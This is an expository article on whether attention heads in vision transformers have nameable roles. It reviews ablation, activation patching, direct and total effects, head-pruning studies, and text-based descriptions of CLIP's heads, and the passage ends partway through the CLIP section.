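# Do attention heads in vision transformers have identifiable roles in image classification? Evidence from interventions

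## Attention heads, and what it means for one to have a role

A vision transformer is a neural network that classifies an image by cutting it into small squares and passing information between them through a stack of layers. Attention heads are the parts that pass this information. Each layer has several heads in parallel, and a common mid-sized model has 144 in total. Researchers want to know whether individual heads have different roles that a person could name, such as supplying the colour of an object, the words on a sign or the scenery behind a bird.

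Knowing whether heads have identifiable roles has practical uses. A classifier that recognises water birds partly by the water will tend to fail on a duck in a car park. If a handful of heads supply the information about water, an engineer could switch them off without retraining the model. But heads may not divide the work so neatly, because training rewards correct predictions regardless of which heads contribute to them. Researchers therefore test for roles by removing, replacing or rescaling a head's output and measuring how the prediction changes.

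### From an image to a prediction

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the standard vision transformer design. The paper's ViT-B/16, the "Base" model with patches 16 pixels wide, splits a 224 by 224 pixel image into 14 × 14 = 196 patches. It flattens the pixels of each patch into a list, multiplies the list by a learned matrix to get a vector of 768 numbers, and adds a learned position embedding that marks where the patch was in the image. It places one more vector, the class token, in front of these 196. The class token starts out the same for every image and belongs to no patch.

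The 197 vectors then go through 12 layers. Each layer has an attention block with 12 heads, the only place where information moves from one position to another, and an MLP block, a small two-layer network that processes every position separately. Both blocks add their output to the vector that was already there. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer the model normalises the vector at the class token and turns it into one score, or logit, per class. The highest score wins. (Some vision transformers average the patch positions instead of using a class token. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that this works about as well once one adjusts the learning rate.)

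The experiments on heads use two families of these models, which differ in how they compute class scores. A supervised classifier learns from images labeled with a fixed set of classes. The training set is usually ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Usually, a single linear layer at the end holds a learned weight vector $w_c$ for each class $c$, and the class score is the dot product of $w_c$ with the final image vector. A ViT-B/16 trained only on ImageNet classifies 77.9% of the test images correctly.

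The second family is CLIP. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained it on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. CLIP has an image encoder, which can be a vision transformer, and a text encoder, and both produce vectors in one shared space. Training raises the cosine similarity between each image and its own text and lowers it for mismatched pairs in the batch. CLIP has no fixed class list, so to classify an image, a user puts each class name into a phrase such as "An image of a gull", encodes the phrases, and picks the one whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the image vector. The text vector takes the place of $w_c$. Researchers can therefore score a head's output against any phrase, not only the classes on a supervised classifier's list, which makes it possible to describe heads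 in words.

### What one head adds

At the class token, the output of head $h$ is

$$o_h=\sum_{i=0}^{N}\alpha_i\,W_h\,z_i,\qquad \alpha_i=\operatorname{softmax}_i\!\left(\frac{q_0\cdot k_i}{\sqrt{D_h}}\right).$$

Here $z_i$ is the normalised vector at position $i$, with the class token at position 0 and the $N$ patches after it. The head computes a query $q_0$ from the class token and a key $k_i$ from each position, both $D_h$ numbers long (64 in ViT-B/16). The softmax turns the dot products of the query with the keys into positive weights that sum to one. The matrix $W_h$ determines what the head takes from a position and the direction of the result in the 768-dimensional space.

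Dosovitskiy and colleagues write the attention block differently, as all the heads' outputs joined end to end and multiplied by one matrix. Multiplying this out gives a sum with one vector per head. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) uses this form to decompose CLIP. Since every block adds to the residual stream, the final vector $x$ at the class token is the sum of the starting vector, 144 head outputs and 12 MLP outputs.

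It would be convenient if the class score split up in the same way. It nearly does. The final layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma(x)$, multiplies by learned numbers $\gamma$ and adds learned numbers $\beta$. With $x_j$ for the separate terms of the sum and $\bar{x}_j$ for the mean entry of each, the score for class $c$ is, up to a constant,

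$$s_c=\sum_j \frac{w_c\cdot\big(\gamma\odot(x_j-\bar{x}_j)\big)}{\sigma(x)}+w_c\cdot\beta .$$

Everything here splits by component except $\sigma(x)$, which depends on all the components together. As a simplified example, suppose normalisation only divides a vector by its length, and two heads add vectors of lengths 3 and 4 at right angles. The sum has length 5, so the heads contribute 0.6 and 0.8. Removing the second head reduces the length to 3, so the first head's contribution rises from 0.6 to 1.0 even though its output has not changed.

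The split is therefore exact for a completed run, with the scale fixed at its recorded value, but it only approximates what happens when a head is removed. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of a language model, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues hold the scale fixed for this reason, and Gandelsman and colleagues take the mean and the scale from the ordinary run. CLIP also divides the image vector by its length before comparing it with text. This length is the same for every class, so dividing by it cannot change which class scores highest for a given image, but it must also be held fixed for the contributions to add up.

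### What an attention map leaves out

The weights $\alpha_i$ are easy to plot over the image as an attention map. If the map has a bright spot on a bird's beak, a reader may conclude that the head supplies information about the beak to the prediction.

An attention map alone doesn't establish a head's role, because it displays $\alpha_i$ but omits $W_h$ and $z_i$. If $W_h$ shrinks the vector at a position with weight 0.9 to near zero, a position with weight 0.1 can dominate the output. Two heads with identical maps can also add different information, such as colour and shape. By the later layers, earlier heads have added information from all over the image to each $z_i$, so the vector at the beak may hold information about the sky. The softmax also makes the weights sum to one on every image, so a head with nothing useful to add still has to put its weight somewhere. Even a large output may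 point in a direction that doesn't affect the class scores.

Attention maps show where a head collects information from. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured how far attention reaches and found that in the lowest layers, some heads attend across much of the image while others attend mainly to nearby patches. Heads therefore differ in reach, but this doesn't establish what any of them contributes to a classification.

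There is also experimental evidence from language models. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews studies in which researchers changed attention patterns drastically and the predictions stayed the same. However, finding a second pattern that gives the same output doesn't seem to prove that the first had no effect. The algebraic argument is stronger, and it applies to both images and text. Attention maps are still a decent way to guess which head to test.

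### Ways to intervene on a head

An intervention runs the model normally up to the chosen head, replaces the head's output with another vector, and then runs the remaining layers. The methods differ in which vector they substitute.

| Intervention | What replaces the head's output on image $x$ |
|---|---|
| Zero ablation | A vector of zeros |
| Mean ablation | The head's average output over a dataset |
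| Resample ablation | The head's output on another image from the dataset |
| Activation patching | The head's output on a matched image that differs from $x$ in one chosen respect |
| Rescaling | The head's own output times a factor $\lambda$ |

Zero ablation deletes everything the head adds. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that mean and resample ablation delete only what varies across the dataset. Different methods can therefore give quite different numbers for the same head. Rescaling with $\lambda=0$ is zero ablation. A factor above 1 amplifies the head, and a negative factor reverses what it adds.

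Activation patching needs more preparation but gives a more specific result. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure for language models, and it applies directly to images. For example, a researcher could use a photograph of a gull over water and an edited copy with the same gull over a car park. They run the model on the copy and save the head's output. They then run it on the original, replace the head's output with the saved one, and measure the change in the "gull" score. Because the bird is the same in both pictures, any change has to do with the background.

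The pair of inputs used for patching determines which components it finds. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the model completes "The Colosseum is in". Patching from a prompt about the Louvre finds the components that handle the landmark, and patching from an Italian translation finds those that handle the language. Ablation doesn't separate these functions, because removing a component removes everything it supplied. One can also patch a single connection. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) defines this as changing a component's output only where one particular later component receives it, while all the others receive the original.

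The choice of measurement matters nearly as much. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the difference between the logits of the right answer and a wrong one, because components add to logits. Probabilities are harder to interpret because adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Accuracy is coarser still, since it changes only when a different class gets the highest score. A head could add half a point to every "gull" score without changing accuracy.

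### Direct and total effect

When a head's output changes, the final vector changes in two ways. The head's own term in the sum is different, and the later layers, which take the residual stream as their input, may produce different outputs as well. McGrath and colleagues borrow the terms for this from the theory of causal inference. The total effect of an intervention is the whole change in the output, with every later component free to react. The direct effect is the change that remains when all other components keep the values they had in the ordinary run. If the intervention replaces $o_h$ with $\tilde{o}_h$ and $d=\tilde{o}_h-o_h$, the direct effect on class $c$ is

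$$\frac{w_c\cdot\big(\gamma\odot(d-\bar{d})\big)}{\sigma(x)},$$

with the scale again at its recorded value.

In a model that predicts from the class token, a head directly affects the prediction only through what it adds at the class token. What it adds at the patch positions can affect the prediction only if a head in a later layer moves it to the class token, so the output of a last-layer head at the patch positions has no effect.

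A component's direct and total effects can differ completely. McGrath and colleagues give a toy case in which one component adds $x$ and a later one adds $-x$, so the first has a direct effect of $x$ and a total effect of zero. The reverse happens in early layers, where a component may add nothing useful directly to the final vector but produce output that later layers depend on. In the 7-billion-parameter language model they tested on 1,209 factual prompts, early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effect. They ablated whole layers, so their numbers don't transfer to single heads. Later components can also make up for part of what an ablated one supplied, which researchers call self-repair. The total effect then understates what the ablated component normally does.

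A figure for a component's "effect" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which effect was measured. Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the direct contributions of all MLP blocks in a CLIP model (ViT-L/14) with their averages, and ImageNet accuracy fell only from 75.3% to 74.1%. This changed only what each MLP block added directly to the final vector. The attention layers still received the real MLP outputs, so the result doesn't show that CLIP can do without its MLP blocks.

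### Important, selective, necessary, sufficient

Papers on attention heads often fail to distinguish four claims about a head, and an invented example helps separate them. Suppose a model classifies gulls, its strongest wrong answer is always "crow", and the heads' contributions add up with no reaction from later layers.

| Contribution to the "gull" score | Gull over water | Gull over land |
|---|---|---|
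| Head A | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Head B | 1.5 | 0 |
| Head C | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Everything else | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Total for "gull" | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Total for "crow" | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The model gets the gull over water right and calls the gull over land a crow.

A head's importance is how much the output changes when the head is removed. Zero-ablating head A lowers the "gull" score by 2.0 points on every image. Ablating B lowers it by 1.5 points on half of them, or 0.75 on average, and ablating C lowers it by 0.1, so A is the most important by a wide margin. But suppose A adds 2.0 points to "gull" on any image, even one of a teapot. Its output then carries no information about the picture and only gives one class a fixed bonus, so although A is important, it has no role in recognising anything. Under mean ablation, A's importance would be zero, because its output always equals its average.

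A head is selective if removing it harms performance on one kind of input or judgement but not on others. Unlike A, B is selective, so it is the candidate for a role despite its lower average effect. C's effect is too small to matter much either way.

Necessity and sufficiency concern an outcome, here the correct answer "gull". On the picture with water, removing A leaves "gull" with 3.0 points and removing B leaves it with 3.5, both below the 4.0 for "crow", so each head is necessary for the correct answer. Removing C leaves 4.9, and the answer doesn't change. To test sufficiency, we run the model on the gull over land and patch in a head's output from the picture with water. Patching B raises the score from 3.5 to 5.0 and corrects the answer, so B is sufficient to restore it. Patching A has no effect because its output is the same on both pictures, so A is not sufficient.

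The last two tests can give different results for the same head. Suppose the example had a duplicate of B, a second head that also adds 1.5 points when water is visible. The gull over water would now score 6.5, and removing either water head would leave 5.0, enough for the right answer, so neither head is necessary. Yet patching either one into the picture over land would still raise its score to 5.0, so each is sufficient. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) derives the same difference between necessity and sufficiency mathematically for an idealised model with redundant components. The reverse can also happen. If a later component adds to the score only when one head supplies "water" and another supplies "white plumage", removing either head makes the answer wrong, but restoring only one has no effect. Heimersheim and Nanda compare the two arrangements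 to OR and AND gates, and warn against inferring necessity from sufficiency or the other way round. They also caution that a late head's saved output already reflects the computation in all earlier layers. If patching that head restores the answer, the information passes through it but may have originated much earlier.

The clearest evidence of how far importance and selectivity can diverge in real models again comes from language models. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, searched five models for the components that mattered most in each of six tasks. For most tasks, ablating the set they found did more damage than ablating a random set of the same size and mix of component types. This control is a good test of importance because removing any dozen parts from a network will do some harm. But each set was also important for nearly all the other tasks. With one method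 of finding the components, ablating a task's own set reduced its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the other tasks' sets did. With a second method, the difference was 5.4 points.

That result is weaker evidence about heads than it may seem, because the sets contained many MLP blocks (over 90% in some models), and a set can be unselective even if a few heads inside it are selective. For heads too, though, beating a random control shows only that the chosen components matter more than average ones. Showing that they matter for something in particular requires a comparison with other tasks or other kinds of image.

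### What a role requires

Even a selective head's description is provisional. Head B adds "gull" points when water is visible, but pictures with water also tend to contain blue, a horizon and boats. If B supplies information about water rather than blue, it should add "gull" points for a crow on a grey, muddy shore but not for a gull in front of a blue wall. If it doesn't, the description is wrong, regardless of the ablation results. A role is therefore a stable, describable kind of information that a head supplies and that changes the model's prediction in the way the description implies.

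A role counts as stable only if its description holds beyond the pictures that suggested it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching results are evidence only about the inputs tested, so the description of B needs to be tested on new images, preferably from another dataset with different birds and photographers. Recurrence across examples isn't enough either. The sets of components that Li and Subramani found were unselective even though, by the first of their methods, a median of 89% of the components for a single example also appeared in the sets for at least half of the other examples of the same task.

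The hardest test of B's role is whether it also appears in other models. A head's number is an accident of training, so head 5 in layer 11 of one network has no special relation to the head with the same number in another network that started from different random weights. The second network passes the test if any of its heads, in any position, does what B does in the first. If none does, the finding about B can still be true, and useful to anyone who wants to repair that one network, but it wouldn't be a finding about vision transformers in general.

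## Removing heads one at a time from ImageNet classifiers

The most direct way to look for roles is to switch off each head in a trained classifier, one at a time, and record what changes. *How Does Attention Work in Vision Transformers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) did this with supervised ImageNet models. The result is early and has some clear gaps, but it contains a complication that matters for all the later work. A head can do the same recognisable thing on every image and still have almost no effect on the predicted class.

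They examined four pretrained models and describe one in detail, with 14 × 14 patches and 12 layers of 12 heads. They number the layers from 0 to 11. Their 1,000 test images come from 20 ImageNet classes, the 10 that the model classifies best and the 10 it classifies worst.

### Four measures of what a removal changes

Li and colleagues remove a head by setting all of its attention weights to zero. This amounts to a zero ablation, and any change in the final prediction is a total effect.

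Two of their measures look at the final prediction. Write $P$ for the intact model's class probabilities, $P_{-h}$ for the probabilities without head $h$, and $y$ for the true class:

$$I^{\text{prob}}_h=P(y)-P_{-h}(y),\qquad I^{\text{JSD}}_h=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P_{-h}\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+P_{-h}).$$

$I^{\text{prob}}$ is the drop in the true class's probability when a head is removed, and it is negative if that probability rises. $I^{\text{JSD}}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's distributions over all classes with and without the head (KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another). In bits, it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Suppose a model gives a picture of a gull 0.6 for "gull" and 0.4 for "crow", and removing a head moves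 the 0.4 from "crow" to "goose". Then $I^{\text{prob}}$ is zero, but $I^{\text{JSD}}$ is 0.4 bits.

The other two measures look only at the attention block that contains the head. With $a_i$ for the block's output at position $i$, $a_i^{-h}$ for the same output without the head, and $D_{\cos}$ for one minus the cosine similarity,

$$I^{\text{CLS}}_h=D_{\cos}\big(a_0,a_0^{-h}\big),\qquad I^{\text{patch}}_h=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}D_{\cos}\big(a_i,a_i^{-h}\big).$$

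$I^{\text{CLS}}$ covers the class token and $I^{\text{patch}}$ averages over the patches. Li and colleagues added them because self-repair can hide a head's contribution in the final prediction.

These block-level measures are limited because they compare the block's output before the model adds it to the residual stream. If that output is small relative to the residual stream, removing a head can rotate it by 90 degrees and still leave the next layer's input nearly unchanged. A high score therefore shows that a head dominates its own block, but not that it matters to later layers.

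### Four heads and what they attend to

Four heads stand out in the results.

| Head | Attention pattern | What changes when it is gone |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0, head 4 | Each patch attends to itself | The prediction, strongly, and its block's output at the patches |
| Layer 0, head 9 | The class token attends to itself | The prediction, strongly, and its block's output at the class token |
| Layer 11, head 5 | The class token attends to parts of the object | The prediction on a picture of a macaw, strongly |
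| Layer 1, head 4 | Each patch attends to the patch above it | Its block's output at the patches, but hardly the prediction |

Li and colleagues also removed parts of single heads. An attention matrix has a row for each position that collects information and a column for each position that information comes from. Each position holds either the class token or a patch, so the matrix has four regions: the class token's attention to itself, the class token's attention to the patches, the patches' attention to the class token, and the patches' attention to each other. Li and colleagues set one or more of these regions to zero, always treating the two that link the class token with the patches as one.

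On the macaw picture, removing head 4 of layer 0 pushed "macaw" out of the model's top five classes. Removing part of the head lowered the probability of "macaw" only if that part included the attention between patches. For head 9 of layer 0, the effect came from the class token's attention to itself. For head 5 of layer 11, it came from the attention between the class token and the patches. Layer 11 is the last layer, so the head's output at the patches cannot affect the prediction, and the effect must come from the class token attending to the patches. It attends to four regions, which match the bird's blue wings.

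These partial removals imply that most of head 9's measured importance should disappear under mean ablation, though Li and colleagues don't draw this conclusion and didn't try mean ablation. In layer 0, the class token is still the same vector for every image. If it attends almost only to itself, the head adds nearly the same vector to it for every image and so supplies almost no information about the image, like head A in the gull example.

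Head 4 is different because it carries information about the image, though it doesn't move any of it between patches. When a patch attends only to itself, the head adds $W_h z_i$ at patch $i$, a fixed linear transformation of what was already there. Li and colleagues suggest that such a head matters early on because the model shouldn't overlook any details. That may be right, but removing the head doesn't test it, because zeroing a large output in the first layer also gives the next 11 layers inputs unlike those in training, and this alone could ruin the prediction.

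Head 5 of layer 11 looks most like a head with a role in classification, but the evidence comes from one picture, of a macaw. Two other pictures show the risk of naming a head's role from a single image. In a picture labeled "overskirt", the model's top two classes were kinds of fence. The class token in head 9 of layer 11 attended to a fence in the background, and removing that head sharply raised the probability of "overskirt". In a picture labeled "sunglass", the class token in the same head attended to the face, and removing the head lowered the probability of "sunglass". Head 10 attended to the person's jersey in that picture, and removing it raised the probability of "sunglass". From the first picture alone, one might have called head 9 a background head, which doesn't fit the second. Some other description might fit both, but finding it would take many more images.

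### A fixed behaviour that hardly affects the answer

Head 4 of layer 1 has the opposite problem. Its description is simple and holds across images: each patch attends to the patch directly above it. Three other heads in layer 1 do the same for the patches to the right, below and to the left, and layer 2 has another set of four.

In the layer 2 heads, patches at the edge of the image that have no neighbour in the relevant direction attend to the class token instead. Li and colleagues interpret this as how information travels row by row to the class token. This seems to get the direction wrong, since a patch that attends to the class token receives information from it. A simpler explanation is that attention weights have to sum to one, and an edge patch's weight can go to the class token without doing harm.

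*Teaching Matters* (2022) had already described heads like these, which it called "Offset Local Attention Heads", and found them in every model it examined. Fixed-offset heads therefore pass the test of recurring in other models, at least in their attention pattern. The paper proposed that the offset lets a head register which side of one feature another is on, whereas a head that attends evenly to a patch's whole neighbourhood can register only that the two are near each other. It concludes that such heads are probably "fundamentally necessary" for vision transformers, which goes too far because it observed the heads without removing them.

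When Li and colleagues removed head 4 of layer 1, its block's output at the patches changed a great deal, and by a similar amount on every image, but the final prediction barely moved. They suggest that head 3 of layer 2, which also attends upwards, compensates for the loss, which would be a case of duplication or self-repair. Their evidence is that the two heads have similar attention patterns, but heads with the same pattern can still add different information. Removing both heads together would be a much better test. If one compensates for the other, removing both should change the prediction far more than the two separate removals added together. Li and colleagues removed only one head at a time, and they list this among their limitations, noting that a head may be important only once another is gone. Because of this design, one of the experts who tried their software at first wrongly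 thought that only three heads mattered for the macaw picture.

*Beyond Head Importance* (2026) partly avoids this problem, though it studies video transformers. Each of its four models has 384 heads, and each of 3,000 trials removes a random quarter of them. The paper measures a head's importance as the average loss of accuracy over the trials that removed it. Any given duplicate of the head is also removed in about a quarter of those trials, so the average includes cases in which that duplicate could not compensate for the loss.

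The image classifier may need information from the patch above and have a spare head to supply it, or this information may matter little for telling ImageNet classes apart. Either way, a head's fixed behaviour shows which positions it connects, not whether it matters to the class decision. That depends on what the head takes from those positions, whether later layers use it, and whether they could have got it elsewhere. Li and colleagues found fixed patterns mostly in the early layers and patterns that follow the image content mostly in the later ones, so the heads that are easiest to describe from their attention tend to be the furthest from the class scores.

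### Where class information appears

Removing a head shows whether the answer depends on it, but not where in the network the vectors begin to favour the right class. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023) looked for this in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space* by applying the final classifier to the vector at any position after any layer. They computed the vector's dot product with each class's weight vector $w_c$, then scored the vector by the rank of the correct class, with 1 for first place and values near 0 for last.

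In all seven models that Vilas and colleagues studied, the average score rose from layer to layer, both at the class token and at the patches. After the last layer, the correct class ranked first for 67% of the patch vectors in a ViT-B/16 and 61% in a ViT-B/32, which uses larger patches. This is surprising, since training applies the classifier only to the class token. The patch vectors contain information about the class, but the model may not use it. Models that predict from the class token don't use the patch vectors after the last layer. Vilas and colleagues also found that the share of images with at least one patch pointing to the correct class was higher than the model's accuracy, so on some images a patch pointed to the correct class while the model predicted a wrong one.

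They ran their interventions on the ViT-B/32:

- Setting all attention between different patches to zero reduced the share of patches with the correct class in first place from 60.73% to 0.12%, about what guessing among 1,000 classes would give.
- Removing the attention between patches and class token left that share unchanged. Patches apparently don't need anything from the class token to come to represent the class, which fits the idea that edge patches only park their attention there.
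- Deleting the patches that show the object reduced the share among the background patches from 56.24% to 38.68%. Deleting the background reduced the share among the object's patches from 71.91% to 44.70%.

The last result means that more than a third of the background patches still pointed to the correct class with the object gone. But all three tests measured the state of the patches, not the model's answer. In a separate test that did measure the answer, Vilas and colleagues ranked patches by how much extra attention to them would favour the correct class, and the model kept its accuracy after losing up to 60% of the lowest-ranked ones. None of their interventions removed an individual head, so they establish that patches need information from one another but don't identify which heads move it.

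### How many heads a classifier can lose

Engineers also remove heads, to make models smaller and faster, and their results can give the impression that most heads do nothing. In *Interpretability-Guided Soft Pruning of Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Książek, Suszyński and colleagues (2026) added an ImageNet classifier to DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on images without labels. Their method gives every head a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights must add up to the number of heads to keep. During training, the weights gradually move to 1 for the chosen heads and 0 for all others. Training then continues with only the chosen heads.

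They retrained the pruned network either by fine-tuning it on the image labels or by distillation, which trained it to reproduce internal activations of the original network. The ImageNet accuracy of the model with 144 heads was as follows:

| Heads kept | Fine-tuned | Distilled |
|---|---|---|
| 144 (original) | 84.1% | – |
| 48 | 79.7% | 82.0% |
| 24 | 74.8% | 80.6% |
| 12 | 64.3% | 77.5% |
| 6 | 58.8% | 73.0% |

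With distillation, removing five sixths of the model's heads lowered its accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. The smallest network had six heads across 12 layers, so at least half of its layers had no attention, but it still reached 73% accuracy.

Książek and colleagues retrained all the pruned networks in the table, though. They froze the attention weights but trained the other parts, including the MLP blocks. A surviving head may therefore have received different inputs and produced different outputs than before, even with its own weights unchanged.

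Gabetni, Curci and colleagues (2025), in *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers*, report accuracy with and without retraining. They kept an average of 8 of the 12 heads per layer in a supervised ViT-B/16 with an accuracy of 80.67%. They chose the heads in two ways. One used the gradient of the loss to estimate the damage from removing each head. The other searched for a subset that preserves both accuracy and the ability to detect images from outside the training classes.

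| Choice of heads | Without retraining | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient estimate | 66.46% | 80.68% |
| Subset search | 73.61% | 80.22% |

Fine-tuning erased a 14-point loss and reversed the order of the two methods. The heads the methods selected overlapped by only 25%. (This presumably refers to the heads they removed, since two sets of 96 kept heads out of 144 must share at least 48.) Two random selections would overlap by 20% or 33%, depending on how one counts. Two largely different sets of heads were thus equally dispensable after retraining, so a dispensable head had not necessarily been doing nothing.

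Retraining after removing a head produces a different network, so the new accuracy doesn't measure what the head contributed to the original. Suppose a head supplies the information that a gull is over water, and an engineer removes that head and retrains the model. Another head may learn to supply the same information, or the model may come to rely on the gull's beak instead. Accuracy recovers either way, although the removed head had a clear role in the original network. Accuracy after retraining measures only whether a network with fewer heads can learn the task.

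Very little retraining can be enough to compensate for pruning. *Retraining-Free Depth Pruning of Vision Transformers* (2026) removed whole layers and then trained only the final classifier for five epochs, after which the vision transformer tolerated removals that had been catastrophic without this training. In *HEART-VIT* (2025), which prunes patches together with heads, a supervised model regained 32.8 points of accuracy, reaching 70.62%. Retraining also makes it hard to attribute changes inside a network to pruning. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) removed individual weights rather than heads and found that fine-tuning an intact model changed several measures of its neurons and features about as much as pruning did. A study that compares a pruned and retrained network with the original therefore also needs a network that was fine-tuned in the same way with nothing removed.

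Accuracy before retraining is better evidence about the original heads, and the choice of heads clearly matters there, because two selections of equal size differed by 7 points. But this is evidence only of importance, and only for 48 heads at a time. Gabetni and colleagues also ran a small test of selectivity. They searched for one set of heads that preserves accuracy and another that preserves detection of images from outside the training classes, again without retraining. The accuracy set classified 73.41% of the images correctly, against 71.11% for the detection set. On detection, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the accuracy set scored 80.80 and the detection set 81.89. Each set did only slightly better at its own task, much like the component sets that Li and Subramani found in language models.

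## Describing CLIP's heads in words and testing the descriptions

Removing heads from a supervised classifier shows which ones its predictions depend on, but researchers still have to guess from attention maps what each head contributes. CLIP allows a more systematic approach because researchers can compare a head's output directly with sentences. Gandelsman and colleagues used such comparisons to list short phrases describing each late head in a CLIP model, and later work on nameable roles in CLIP mostly builds on their paper.

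A list of phrases describes a head's output, but only an intervention can show whether the head changes predictions in the way the phrases suggest. Researchers have labeled far more heads than they have tested this way.

### Splitting the image vector by layer, head and patch

CLIP's image encoder ends by multiplying the final class-token vector by a learned matrix $P$, which carries it into the space shared with text. Multiplying a sum by a matrix is the same as multiplying each term and then adding, so every component's output gets its own vector in the shared space. A head's output is also a sum, over the positions it attends to. The part that head $h$ of layer $l$ takes from position $i$ is therefore

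$$c_{i,l,h}=P\,\alpha_i^{l,h}\,W^{l,h}\,z_i^{l-1},$$

and the whole image vector is

$$M(I)=P\,z_0^{0}+\sum_{l}P\,m_l+\sum_{l}\sum_{h}\sum_{i}c_{i,l,h}.$$

Here $z_0^0$ is the class token's starting vector and $m_l$ is the output of layer $l$'s MLP block at the class token. $P$ includes the scale of the final normalisation, which is held at its recorded value.

In ViT-L/14, which has 24 layers of 16 heads and 257 positions, the largest sum has 98,688 vectors per image. Adding them over positions gives one vector per head, and adding them over layers and heads gives one vector per patch. The dot product of any of these vectors with a text vector measures how much it contributes to the image's similarity to the text.

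The split by patch works quite well in practice, although earlier layers have already mixed information between positions, which could have made it meaningless. Gandelsman and colleagues scored each patch against the name of the object in the picture and used the scores to separate the object from its background. They classified 75.2% of pixels correctly on a standard test, against 70.3% for the best of the earlier methods they compared.

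All the models tested came from OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. To find which layers matter directly, the researchers replaced layers' direct contributions with their averages over ImageNet and measured accuracy. Averaging all the MLP blocks together lowered accuracy from 70.2% to 67.0% in ViT-B/16 and from 78.0% to 76.3% in ViT-H/14. The loss in ViT-L/14 was similarly small. The researchers then averaged the attention layers, starting from the first and adding one at a time. Accuracy barely changed until they reached the last four layers, then dropped sharply. What the heads take from the class token's own position mattered little.

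Most of the direct effect therefore comes from what the heads in the last four layers collect from the patches. Gandelsman and colleagues set out to describe these heads, of which ViT-L/14 has 64. This method would miss an early head that only prepares information for later ones.

### How TextSpan chooses its phrases

The algorithm, TextSpan, takes a head's outputs on many images and a large pool of candidate sentences. It looks for the sentences whose directions account for most of the variation in the outputs. If $c_k$ is the head's output on image $k$, $\bar c$ is the average output over $K$ images, and $\mathcal T$ is a set of sentences, the quantity to maximise is

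$$V(\mathcal T)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big\|\operatorname{Proj}_{\mathcal T}(c_k-\bar c)\big\|^2,$$

where $\operatorname{Proj}_{\mathcal T}$ keeps only the part of a vector that lies in the directions of the chosen sentences. Trying every possible set would take far too long, so TextSpan picks one sentence at a time:

1. Encode all the sentences and keep only the part of each text vector that lies in the space of the head's outputs.
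2. Take the dot product of each sentence with the head's output on every image, and compute the variance of these numbers across images.
3. Choose the sentence with the highest variance.
4. Subtract the chosen direction from all the head's outputs and from all the remaining sentences.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the list is long enough.

An invented example shows why step 4 is needed. Suppose a head's outputs on four images are (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1), and the pool contains "red" at (1, 0), "crimson" at (0.8, 0.6) and "round" at (0, 1). The variances are 9 for "red", 6.12 for "crimson" and 1 for "round", so "red" comes first. Without the subtraction, "crimson" would come second, though it mostly repeats "red". The subtraction reduces "crimson" to (0, 0.6), with a variance of 0.36, and leaves "round" with a variance of 1, so "round" comes second.

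The example also shows how TextSpan can mislead. If the pool had no word for roundness, TextSpan would choose "crimson" second, solely for the part of its vector unrelated to redness. A reader would see "red, crimson" and conclude that the head supplies only colour. Phrases further down a list are especially likely to mislead in this way, because by then TextSpan has subtracted several directions from every sentence.

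The choice of pool therefore matters a lot. Gandelsman and colleagues had ChatGPT write general image descriptions, looked at the first results, and then asked it for more sentences of the kinds they had noticed, such as colours and letters, ending up with 3,498 in total. This is a sensible search strategy, but it also means the pool had many sentences to match a head responding to colour and none for a head responding to something nobody thought of.

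A head's list of descriptions also depends on the images used, since it can only reflect what varies among them. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) avoids this dependence by describing CLIP's heads from their weight matrices alone. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) presents Head Pursuit, a related method for models that generate text.

To check the lists, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced each late head's direct contribution in ViT-L/14 with its projection onto 60 chosen sentences, and replaced everything else with its average. Accuracy was 72.8%, against 75.3% for the intact model. This small drop is only weak evidence that the sentences describe the heads. Each head builds its output from just 64 numbers, so its outputs fill a space of about 64 dimensions, and 60 independent directions cover nearly all of that space whatever the sentences mean. The comparison between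 pools is more informative. At every list length tested, from 10 to 60, the ChatGPT sentences preserved more accuracy than common English words or random vectors did.

### Heads with a clear label and heads without one

Some of the resulting lists are strikingly uniform. These are examples from ViT-L/14, with layers and heads numbered from 0:

| Head | Some of its top phrases | Label |
|---|---|---|
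| Layer 21, head 11 | "Picture taken in Cyprus", "Photo taken in Seoul, South Korea" | Location |
| Layer 22, head 1 | "An isosceles triangle", "A sphere" | Shape |
| Layer 22, head 11 | "A charcoal gray color", "Image with a red color" | Colour |
| Layer 23, head 10 | "Image with six subjects", "An image of the number 10" | Counting |
| Layer 21, head 6 | "thrilling motorsport race", "Serene countryside sunrise" | None |

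When Gandelsman and colleagues retrieved the images on which a head's output was closest to its top phrase, the images matched the phrase. They also used single heads to search for similar images. A colour head returned images with similar colours, and a counting head returned images with the same number of objects.

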